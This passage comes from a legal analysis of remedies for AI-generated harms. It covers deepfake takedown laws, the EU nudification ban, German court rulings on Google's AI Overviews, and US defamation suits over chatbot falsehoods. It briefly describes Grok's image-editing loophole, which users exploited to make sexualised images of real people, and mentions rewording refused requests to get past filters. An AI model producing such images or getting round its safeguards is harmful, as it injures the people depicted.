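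From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California will have to detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies content as AI-generated, and avoid knowingly removing it. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the new laws as prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark. The platform duty is narrower, because under the text published in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) it applies only where preserving the data is technically feasible and the data follows a widely adopted standard. Even so, it targets the failure that Indicator repeatedly found.

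China's rules require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden records and label the content accordingly. A user can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but the provider then has to keep a log for at least six months. That log could help identify whoever requested the picture of the physiotherapist in handcuffs.

### After the detector finds a match

Suppose a journalist runs the forum post through a detector and gets a match. The physiotherapist knows which company to write to, and the company can't easily claim the text came from somewhere else. She can also search the web for the accusation and have the journalist test each copy. Copies that match are evidence of how far the chatbot's answer has spread, and she can send a takedown notice for each one.

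None of this changes the chatbot's answer to the next patient. An "AI-generated" label doesn't show that the conviction is invented, because the same label would appear on a correct answer about her opening hours. The provider still has to filter the chatbot's answers or change the model.

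## Removing sexual deepfakes and banning the tools that make them

Sexual deepfakes are realistic pictures or videos, made or altered with AI, that show a real person naked or in a sexual act. Lawmakers have responded to them with takedown rules and duties on the companies whose tools make them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, cites research finding that up to 95% of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women.

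Suppose someone copies the physiotherapist's portrait from her practice's website, uses an app to turn it into a fake nude and posts the result on an American social network.

### The Take It Down Act

The US law on sexual deepfakes grew out of a school case. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) recounts how students used "nudify" tools in October 2023 to make fake explicit images of two classmates from their social media photos. The victims' families asked for federal action, and the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act makes it a crime in certain circumstances to publish intimate images and places duties on platforms.

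The platform duties cover websites and social networks that host users' content. They apply to real pictures as well as fakes, so the physiotherapist doesn't have to prove that an app made this one. She doesn't need to own the copyright either. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025), the person shown or an authorized representative can make a request, so a friend who comes across the picture would need her authorization.

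Her request must identify the picture and give enough information for the platform to find it. It must also include her signature, her contact details and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that someone distributed the picture without her consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.

A victim cannot sue a platform under the Take It Down Act for missing the 48-hour removal deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act and can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *The Take It Down Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk* (2025). Techopedia reports that enforcement began on 19 May 2026, and Newsroom America reported a day later that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How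 to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours. Warning letters carry no penalty, and they don't show how many pictures platforms removed on time.

The Act's removal duty doesn't clearly cover the app that made the picture. If the app only gives the file to its user, it has published nothing that the physiotherapist could find and report.

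### Finding the same picture again

Platforms can look for copies with image fingerprinting, which recognizes a known picture without keeping the picture itself. A simple version works like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a gray grid, nine squares wide and eight high.
2. It compares each square with the one to its right and writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a fingerprint of 64 digits.
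3. It compares this fingerprint with those of known pictures and reports a match if only a few digits differ.

A fingerprint, unlike the hash in signed metadata, barely changes when a platform resizes or compresses the picture, because resizing and compression rarely reverse which of two neighboring areas is brighter. Nobody can reconstruct the picture from 64 digits, so a victim can share the fingerprint without sharing the picture. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of the agency's advice to victims, links to StopNCII.org, a service that works this way.

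The platform still has to choose how many differences to allow. If the digits in the fingerprints of unrelated pictures were as random as coin tosses, two fingerprints would differ in 32 places on average, and the chance of 10 or fewer differences would be about 1 in 100 million. But a platform that allowed 10 differences and compared every upload with a million known pictures would still wrongly match about 1% of uploads. The real rate would be higher, because many pictures share features such as a bright sky at the top. Practical systems therefore use longer fingerprints.

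Heavy cropping can defeat the simple version, and it's unclear whether a cropped picture counts as an "identical" copy under the Act. American Action Forum's *Take It Down Act Addressing Free Speech and Privacy Concerns* criticizes the duty to find copies as vague.

Fingerprinting does not help find a new picture of the same person, because the 64 digits describe a pattern of light and dark, not the physiotherapist's face. If the app makes a second fake with a different pose and background, its fingerprint will probably differ from the first about as much as that of a stranger's picture would, so she has to find and report the new one too. A platform could search for her face instead, but it would need to store biometric data about her, and the search would also find her ordinary portraits. To exclude those, it would have to add a nudity detector, and even then it could not tell whether she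 had consented.

### Grok's image editor

In early 2026 this weakness became a practical problem with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI has built into the social network X. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that updates to Grok's image-editing tools created a loophole that let users generate obscene images of innocent people, often women and minors. Regulators opened investigations. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt describes a widely promoted use of Grok to put people, including children, in bathing suits.

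Removing one of these pictures did not stop the editor from making another from the same photograph. A 48-hour deadline gives a moderator little time, but an image generator needs far less to make a new picture. Closing the loophole, by contrast, would protect people whose photographs nobody had yet uploaded.

JURIST adds that people have used the episode to argue for continuous monitoring of safety controls. A test before release would have missed the loophole if it appeared only with a later update.

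### What the EU has banned

EU lawmakers and member states agreed to ban such systems after global outrage over Grok's images, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the ban, told Kitson's outlet that victims had had to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that the EU was now "stopping it at source".

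The ban is an amendment to Article 5 of the AI Act. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

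A company may not offer a system in the EU if making this material is its intended purpose. That describes a typical nudification app. A general-purpose image editor has a different purpose, but its provider still breaks the law if both of these conditions hold:

- The system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
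- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain the amendment, list possible safeguards. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, restrict use, detect abuse and accept complaints, though it may not need to do all of these. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get around them. Rewording a refused request would presumably count as one.

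One bad picture therefore does not prove a violation. But if the physiotherapist could show the provider a prompt that repeatedly produced nude pictures from ordinary portraits, the provider would have to fix the problem. She would be reporting a fault in the tool, much as the music publishers can report failing guardrails under their agreement with Anthropic without giving a URL.

The ban also applies to people who use a system to make this material, even if they have to get around its safeguards. The AI Act calls these users "deployers", but its definition leaves out personal, non-professional activity. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) is therefore probably too broad in reporting that the ban covers anyone who uses an app this way. A student who made a fake picture of a classmate at home would more likely be prosecuted under criminal law, which the ban leaves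 in place.

| | US platform duties | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 19 May 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Who must act | Platforms that host users' content | Providers of AI systems, and deployers who make the material |
| What triggers the duty | A valid request about a picture | Offering or using the system |
| What the law requires | Removal within 48 hours, and reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | No purpose-built tools, and adequate safeguards in other tools that could foreseeably make the material |
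| Who can enforce it | The FTC | National authorities and the EU's AI Office, or individuals in court |

The last row comes partly from the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, which says people can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. The Commission can act as the supervisory authority when a company embeds an AI system in a very large platform, as xAI has done with Grok on X.

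Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification start-up with a turnover of €500,000 would risk a fine of at most €35,000, which might not deter it. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which would hurt such a company more.

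On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. The Commission says app stores are often the main way users reach these apps. Removal from the two largest app stores may be harder for an app maker outside the EU to ignore than a fine.

### False complaints and overbroad bans

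Miers accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the Take It Down Act "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform that leaves a reported picture up risks action by the FTC. The law firm ZwillGen explains that if the platform removes the picture, the Act protects it from claims over the removal, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Removing anything doubtful is therefore safer for the platform.

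American Action Forum adds that little stops someone from lying in a takedown request, impersonating the person shown or reporting a picture that isn't intimate. The person who posted the picture has almost no recourse. False copyright complaints got *Press Gazette*'s reporting removed from Google even though copyright law offers a counter-notice.

Some false requests under the Take It Down Act should be easier to spot than false copyright claims. A moderator can see at once that a news article contains no intimate picture, but would have to read two articles to find out whether one copies the other. Consent is harder to judge, because a picture that an adult performer published willingly can look the same as one that a former partner leaked. American Action Forum suggests giving the poster a right of appeal. This need not delay removal, since a platform could take the picture down within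 48 hours and restore it if the poster later proved consent.

Bans on tools raise a different free-speech problem. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. xAI has a commercial interest in winning, but Masnick also considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional, even though he thinks people should shun both nudification apps and the use of Grok for nudification.

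The EU's drafters tried to avoid this objection by keeping their ban narrow. It excludes cartoonish pictures, medical uses and edits, such as a new background, that don't increase nudity or change the sexual activity shown. A tool for making intimate pictures of consenting adults remains lawful if it can reliably collect and demonstrate their consent. According to the recitals, the ban is a proportionate limit on free expression. That reasoning would not settle a case in the United States, where the First Amendment applies.

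The ban's narrow wording also leaves out realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, including some of those that made Grok notorious. A fake picture of the physiotherapist in an ordinary swimsuit would probably fall outside the ban. She might still have a claim under data protection law or national rules on the use of a person's image.

### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards are hardest to enforce on open-weight models because users can remove them. According to the EU's recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how a developer distributed its system, for example as an open-source release.

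Anyone who turns a general-purpose open-weight model into a nudification tool and offers it to others in the EU becomes responsible for a system with a prohibited purpose. The original developer may not be liable if the change required "significant technical modification". Retraining the model on thousands of pictures would probably qualify, but installing a ready-made add-on in a few minutes might not. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, may make the boundary clearer.

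None of this stops a determined person with a suitable computer from making deepfakes at home, but the ban can reduce the number of people who try. The students in the 2023 school case used ready-made tools, and at least some people like them would presumably give up if they had to install and modify a model themselves.

### Applying these rules to text

The physiotherapist can complain about a fake nude picture by saying that she did not consent to it. The picture's accuracy doesn't matter. Consent would be the wrong test for text, because a candidate for mayor could use it to suppress a true report of a recent conviction. A rule that covered only false statements would avoid this, but 48 hours may be too short to check the evidence in a disputed case.

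A ban on the tools is also harder to extend to other harms. An image generator can refuse to make nude pictures of identifiable people and lose few lawful uses, but a chatbot that refused to mention any named person's crimes would be useless for questions about court cases.

The EU's requirement to correct reported misuse fits text better because it applies to what a system can generate again, not to a file at a web address. But "misuse" implies that a user wanted the harmful result, whereas the patient asked an innocent question and the chatbot made up the conviction. A version for text would have to cover the system's own errors.

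It would also have to define "reproducible". Someone who finds a loophole in an image editor can usually demonstrate it in a few attempts, but a few tests of a chatbot can easily miss an accusation it makes only rarely. The provider could run thousands of tests, so a workable rule might require it to do so after a credible complaint, without first making the physiotherapist reproduce the answer.

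## Whether the provider is a speaker or an intermediary

A newspaper is responsible for a false accusation it prints, whereas a web host can usually wait for a complaint and then remove the accusation. If the law treats a chatbot's provider like the newspaper, the physiotherapist can sue over the invented conviction itself. If the law treats it like the host, she has to complain first and can win only if the provider then fails to act. Several German courts have faced this choice in cases about AI answers, and the fullest reasoning comes from Munich.

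### A bookshop mistaken for a scam

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") to searches for the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, reports in its judgment that on 20 January Google's AI Overview then confirmed that the shop was known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the shop lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, and often changed names and web addresses to make itself hard to identify. The overview also linked the shop to other companies that it associated with subscription traps.

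A second overview, on 26 January, added that the shop billed people for things like "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place. Both overviews included advice for victims and cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the bookshop.

The shop belongs to a publishing house with 12 imprints, which sued Google together with a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. They swore that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google produced nothing to the contrary.

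The publishers' lawyers had first sent Google a letter and an email on 2 February demanding that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced an overview that was similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked them for more information. The overviews later changed, and new ones included an explicit warning not to confuse the bookshop with the dubious company.

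Google argued that it only ran a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information, and that it had to act only when told about an obvious violation. It said the publishers' complaints did not meet this test because it could not know whether the publishers had links to the other companies. Customers had also complained on review sites about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. Google also said the text had changed through machine learning, so it had done its duty and there was no risk of repetition.

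### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law lets the victim of an unlawful statement seek an injunction against an "interferer" (*Störer*), even one that was not at fault. A direct interferer causes the harm itself, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm that someone else causes. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers. Google could therefore normally wait for notice of an obvious violation before acting.

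The Munich court held that Google was a direct interferer. The AI overview opened with "Yes", sorted the allegations under its own headings and finished with recommendations, rather than just listing links with short extracts. None of the linked pages had this arrangement. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

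The court gave even more weight to the overview's content. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. The overview had apparently merged several businesses into one, much as Copilot merged the journalist Martin Bernklau with the defendants whose trials he had covered.

If Google had been only an intermediary for such a claim, the publishers might have had nobody to sue. The websites behind the overview had not made the accusation, so a court could not order them to stop. Google would have had to act only on obvious violations, so victims whose cases needed closer examination would not have been protected. Bernklau's criminal complaint had failed because of a similar gap.

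The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had limited the duties of search engines because people cannot use the web without them and because their operators have no contact with the people who write the pages they list. LG München I found that neither reason applied here, because the links already make the web usable without the overview, and Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting anyone.

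Google replied that users can see the links and know that they should verify AI answers. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside differs from it, because many people read only the front page. The overview also made sense by itself, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The court added that the overview would be much less useful than Google said it was if people had to open every link before they could rely on it.

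The judgment also covers claims that had some basis in the sources. The statements that the publishers were unreachable by phone and failed to unlock paid digital content may have come from customers' reviews. The court held that Google had made these claims its own by rewording them. Because they were damaging statements of fact, Google had to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough. On this reasoning, an overview that paraphrased the blogger's post about the physiotherapist would be Google's statement too, even though she could also sue the blogger.

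The court gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression. It accepted that a company can rely on this freedom, but described the overview as the result of an algorithm and mainly a business activity, not the expression of anyone's conviction. The court therefore treated the text as Google's own when assigning responsibility, but not as the opinion of anyone at Google when deciding how much protection it deserved. These positions are compatible, since a company can be responsible for a product that expresses nobody's views, but they leave providers with a speaker's liability and less than a speaker's usual protection.

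### Notice, repetition and the appeal

The court refused Google both the DSA's safe harbour for hosts and the notice-and-takedown privilege that German courts give search engines. But it did not rule that Google must check every overview before anyone complains. It said a duty to check might arise only on notice, and left the question open because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. After that, Google could not limit itself to obvious violations. It should have compared the overview with its sources, and the court found that it had not.

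This part of the judgment fits awkwardly with the rest, because a speaker is normally responsible from the moment it speaks, while a duty that begins with a complaint is typical of an intermediary. The difference could decide a claim for damages, though it did not affect the injunction. If the physiotherapist lost patients in January because of a false overview and complained in February, she could recover the January losses only if Google's responsibility began before her complaint.

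Google's argument that the text had already changed also failed. The court accepted that searches no longer produced the old overviews. But Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims returned, which is the usual way to remove the risk of repetition in German law. Even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the claims again. The publishers therefore did not have to prove that the claims would return. This helps claimants in cases about generated text, because a few tests that don't reproduce a claim are weak evidence that it won't return.

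The injunction bars most of the claims the publishers had listed, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts impose such fines only on a company that is at fault, so Google might avoid one if a claim reappeared despite serious precautions. The order is not limited to Germany. The court rejected two requests, one because the publishers had not shown that a claim about their working with a debt collector was false, and the other because the statement did not appear in either overview, although readers might have inferred it.

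Google objected that the order would be too vague unless it specified the search terms and the overview's source pages. The court disagreed, because the publishers had attached the two overviews and listed the claims they wanted banned. The injunction identifies the banned text by what it claims and about whom, rather than by the address that a takedown notice must include.

The judgment is interim, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

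### A perfume dispute in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, took a very different view of the same product. A company in a perfume group had sued over AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. When users asked for "scent twins" of a branded perfume, both features listed cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks without permission and competing unfairly.

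A company "uses" a trademark under EU law only if it controls how the sign appears and makes it part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that Google did neither. A reasonably attentive user would see the AI text as a new format for search results, and would not expect Google to write its own content. The text's content depended on which pages matched the question. Advertisements for imitations above some of the overviews made no difference, because the Court of Justice of the European Union had already held that selling keyword advertising is not use of the trademark. The competition claim failed because a search engine does not compete with a perfume company, and any boost to the sellers of imitations was a side effect.

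The different legal tests explain much of the conflict, since Google can be responsible for an accusation without using a name to sell anything. The facts also differed. The perfume company objected to any AI answer that named its brands, whatever the source, and did not complain that Google had invented the comparisons. It also told the court that it was not accusing Google of failing to act on a complaint, so the judgment leaves open whether Google could be liable on that ground.

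The courts still disagree about how much control Google has over the text. The Munich court held that Google alone influences the algorithms behind it, while the Berlin court held that Google has no decisive influence on what it contains. Both are partly right. Google does not choose the answer to a particular question, but it designs and configures the system that generates it, and can change that system after a complaint. Control over the system seems more relevant to an injunction, which concerns future answers.

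Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two judgments, leans toward the Berlin judgment. The firm warns that making providers responsible for every generated answer could lead them to restrict too much. This is a real concern, because many people learn about actual scams by searching for a company's name and "scam", and an overview that avoided the subject would not warn them. The firm also cites the EU's code of practice on transparency, which does not treat providers as having written all their models' output. That argument is weaker, because the code covers marking and labeling AI content and does not settle who is liable for a defamatory answer.

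Despite their differences, the two courts agreed that a claimant does not have to identify the web pages an AI answer draws on. The Berlin court would have required the addresses only if the perfume company had asked Google to stop processing particular search results.

### A post by Grok and a doctor in Aachen

The first of these German orders concerned a public post by the chatbot Grok's account on X. On 6 August 2025, the account answered a user's question by listing organizations that supposedly depended on state funding, including Campact, a campaign group that says it receives no state money. LG Hamburg (2025) ordered the account's operator to stop making the claim. The order omits the operator's name, but heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies it as xAI.

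The court held that the operator had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account. It made no difference that an AI had written them, because users would take them seriously given that Grok claims to base its statements on facts. The order explained this in only a few sentences, and the operator had offered no evidence that the claim was true. The post also had a web address and was still online, so an ordinary takedown could have removed it. The decision therefore gives less guidance about answers in private chats than the Munich judgment does.

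The case most similar to the physiotherapist's comes from Aachen. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that a doctor and former professor at a university hospital learned from a colleague in August 2026 what Google's AI Mode showed about him. When given his name and the German word for suspension from work, it described a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor.

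The doctor wrote to Google the same day, explained the mistake and asked for deletion. Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also achieved nothing, and searches with other words produced similar texts. The Aachen court then held Google responsible as an interferer and banned the false answers in urgent proceedings, less than seven weeks after the doctor found out about them. The data protection complaints against OpenAI have taken much longer, and the oldest has been open since 2024.

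Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability. He also cites a Frankfurt decision that accepted liability in principle under competition law and a Hamm judgment that relied on unfair competition law. But he omits the Berlin judgment, so he overstates how much the courts agree. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could produce the first ruling with nationwide authority. None of these decisions binds a French court hearing the physiotherapist's case.

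### Whether ChatGPT is a search engine under the DSA

The safe harbour that Google lost in Munich is for hosts. The DSA also has a category for very large online search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to September 2025, and late that year the European Commission was assessing whether the service belonged in the category.

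The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. This describes ChatGPT better when it retrieves pages than when it answers from its parameters alone. If ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, OpenAI could try to use that as evidence that it is an intermediary. But designation mainly adds duties, such as assessing risks to society and submitting to audits, and does not determine who is responsible for a particular answer. Google lost its case in Munich even though Google Search has been designated since 2023.

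### Section 230 and the question of who created the text

In the United States, the equivalent dispute is about Section 230's definition of an "information content provider". The statute protects a service only for information "provided by another information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A service can therefore lose its protection for a statement it only helped to develop.

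Courts have had to decide how much a website can contribute to users' content before it loses the protection of section 230. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a website for finding roommates that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that section 230 did not protect these questions, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. Section 230 did protect the site from liability for what users wrote in an open comments box.

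A provider's best argument is that its model only processes what other people have written. Courts have protected services that transform information as well as those that pass it on. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Yelp's star ratings were users' content, even though Yelp's software had calculated them from many reviews. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected Google when it turned addresses supplied by fraudulent locksmiths into pins on a map. An AI Overview that accurately summarizes a page could count as another transformation of this kind. The provider can also point to the user, whose prompt determines the subject and often the tone of the answer.

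The *Zeran* court's policy concern about excessive deletion also applies to chatbots, because a provider could protect itself by having its model refuse to discuss anyone's criminal record.

The argument against protection starts from the words "in part" in the definition of an information content provider. A star rating is calculated from reviews by a fixed formula, but the conviction that AI Mode attributed to the doctor did not come from anything in his own record. A synthesized claim has no other information content provider. Protecting the AI provider would therefore leave the victim with no one to sue, even in principle, unlike in *Zeran*. This gap troubled the Munich court.

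Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote section 230, have said they do not think it covers generative AI. Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. These statements do not bind courts, but they suggest that providers cannot count on section 230 as a defense.

The answer may depend on where the accusation came from:

| What the chatbot does | Who created the accusation | Case for section 230 |
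|---|---|---|
| Quotes the blogger's post accurately | The blogger | Strong |
| Paraphrases the post without changing its meaning | The blogger, though the wording is the model's | Arguable |
| Turns the blogger's "I heard she was investigated" into "a court convicted her" | The blogger in part, but the model added the conviction | Weak |
| Invents the conviction | Nobody outside the provider | Very weak |

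This rule would be workable, but applying it requires evidence about the source, which the physiotherapist often won't have when she sues.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that section 230 is a defense to liability and not an immunity from suit. This affects when a company can appeal. A defendant with an immunity from suit can usually appeal at once if a judge refuses to dismiss the case, because the immunity protects it from having to go through a trial, but a defendant with an ordinary defense usually has to wait for the final judgment. An AI company in California that fails to get a federal lawsuit dismissed under section 230 will therefore normally have to go on to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence. In the physiotherapist's case, the evidence could include the provider's logs, which would show how often its chatbot had accused her and whether it had retrieved the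 blogger's post.

### American lawsuits over false AI answers

Even without section 230, a victim has to prove defamation. That normally requires a false and damaging statement about the victim, publication to at least one other person, and fault. Under a Supreme Court rule from 1964, public figures must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually need to show only negligence.

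Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights organization. The journalist had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit that did not involve Walters. The journalist soon found out that the answer was wrong and did not publish it.

Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI made between 14 August and 17 October, including accusations of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the leg. He had previously sued Meta over its chatbot, a case he later dropped. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the Google dispute as one about Bard, the company's earlier chatbot. But according to Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Bard's statements are only background and Starbuck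 is not suing over them.

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence | 24 July 2026, before any evidence |
| Publication | One journalist, who did not believe the answer | Two people who asked Starbuck about it, and allegedly 2.8 million users |
| Disclaimers | The user saw them, and they counted against Walters | The court could not yet consider them |
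| Fault | No evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer was probably false | Alleged deliberate bias and ignored warnings |
| Complaint before the statements | None | Posts on X in 2023 and 2024, and letters in July and August 2025 |
| Result | OpenAI won | The case continues |

These outcomes conflict less than they seem to. Walters lost on the evidence, while Starbuck only had to describe a claim that might conceivably succeed. That is Delaware's test at this stage, and it is more lenient than the federal one. The judge, Meghan Adams, also stressed that she was not deciding the new questions about AI. For this motion, Google accepted that an AI answer can be defamatory, and none of its three arguments relied on section 230, so the ruling leaves both points open.

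Some of Starbuck's evidence of publication is very thin. The figure of 2,843,917 users came from Google's AI, as did the claim that Google had deliberately built a bias against him into it. Adams declined to dismiss either statement because, without evidence, she could not rule out that the AI had access to the truth. A language model has no built-in record of its past conversations or its makers' motives, so unless Google had connected it to such records, both answers probably had no factual basis. The two people who approached Starbuck are better evidence, if he can find them again. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that they would eventually have to be named and questioned.

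The Delaware court also refused to require proof that anyone had believed the statements, because under Delaware law it is enough that a recipient would understand them as defamatory. By Google's account, the Georgia court asked both whether a reasonable reader could have been misled and whether the actual reader was. The difference matters with chatbots because a victim often hears about an accusation from someone who doubted it enough to ask about it.

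Google says that its AI carries a warning about accuracy. In Georgia, such warnings helped OpenAI by making it less reasonable to take the answer as fact and less likely that the company had acted with malice. Adams did not have the text of Google's warning or know who had seen it, so she left the matter for later. A general warning should carry less weight once a provider knows about a specific false claim, because a patient who reads that answers may contain mistakes still doesn't know that the physiotherapist's supposed conviction is one of them.

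Prior notice may be Starbuck's strongest point. Google's legal department received his letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements came afterward. The first came two days after the second letter, which is very little time to fix a model, but the last came more than nine weeks after it. The court had not seen the letters, so nobody can yet say whether they mentioned the same accusations. Starbuck will also have to prove that the people responsible for the AI's answers knew, because actual malice depends on the state of mind of individuals in the company. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers did not show this, but Adams replied that the legal department might include the people responsible for policing the answers.

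In *Zeran*, AOL's knowledge of the false advertisements made no difference because section 230 protected it. If an AI provider lacks that protection, a complaint to it creates evidence of fault for every later repetition of the false statement.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar firms. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim, so it may be able to name people who believed it and put a figure on the damage. Walters could do neither. If the court treats the company as a private plaintiff, Wolf River will also need to show only that Google was negligent. Evidence that Google had been warned before the overview appeared would help to prove negligence,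 but Wolf River could also argue that Google should have tested its product better.

The physiotherapist would probably also count as a private individual. Her patient saw the accusation, which meets the publication requirement. If she sent the provider her certificate of a clean criminal record and the chatbot accused her again a month later, the provider would struggle to claim it had taken reasonable care, unless it could show what it had done in between.

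## Which company should owe what duty, and when

A court that holds a provider responsible for its chatbot's text, as the Munich court did, still has to decide when the provider's duty begins and what the duty requires. Sometimes another company or the user can better prevent the harm. The next table compares five possible rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Who owes it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
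| Notice and blocking | A complaint with evidence that a claim is false | Reasonable steps to stop the model repeating the claim | The provider | Damages for repeats after the complaint |
| Negligence | Harm that reasonable care would have prevented | Careful design and testing | Any company that should have taken the precaution | Damages |
| Product liability | Harm from a defective product | To supply a product without defects | The manufacturer, and sometimes the makers of components | Damages |
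| "AI harbour" | A company's failure to meet the conditions for its role | Different for data suppliers, developers and deployers | Each company for its own part | The company loses its immunity, and the victim can bring an ordinary claim |
| Immunity for the provider | A user asks for the harmful text or republishes it | Not to solicit or spread it | The user | Damages from the user |

### Notice and blocking

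Suppose the physiotherapist sends the provider a copy of the chatbot's answer and her certificate of a clean criminal record. In *Large Libel Models*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes that the provider should then have to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation. If it refused, it would knowingly or recklessly communicate a falsehood each time the chatbot repeated the accusation. That might satisfy even the actual malice standard, which American public figures have to meet.

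*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft on The Volokh Conspiracy blog, describes how a provider could filter finished answers against a list of known falsehoods. The provider would add an entry whenever someone shows that a claim is false.

Volokh compares the company to a bookseller, which doesn't write the books it sells but can be liable under American law once it learns that a particular book is defamatory. He is answering the objection that nobody at the company wrote the accusation, so nobody there knew it was false or intended to publish it. Some courts have applied the same principle to property owners who leave up a stranger's defamatory notice after a complaint, although an Ohio court declined to do so in 1970. Volokh also cites a 1989 Supreme Court case in which nobody at a newspaper listened to available recordings that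 supported the plaintiff's side. The court held that deliberately avoiding the truth could amount to actual malice. A provider that never opened the physiotherapist's certificate would be in a similar position.

People could also use the procedure to hide the truth. Suppose a candidate for mayor has a real conviction for corruption and tells the provider that the chatbot invented it. If the provider then stops the chatbot from mentioning the conviction, the newspaper that reported it may never find out, whereas the newspaper could defend its article against a takedown notice sent to a web host.

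Volokh would limit the duty. He is inclined to think that a provider shouldn't have to investigate a genuine dispute when its model has accurately reported a credible source. The provider could search the news before adding an entry, and refuse the candidate's request if it found the article. It should also review old entries, because a court may later convict someone whose record is clean today.

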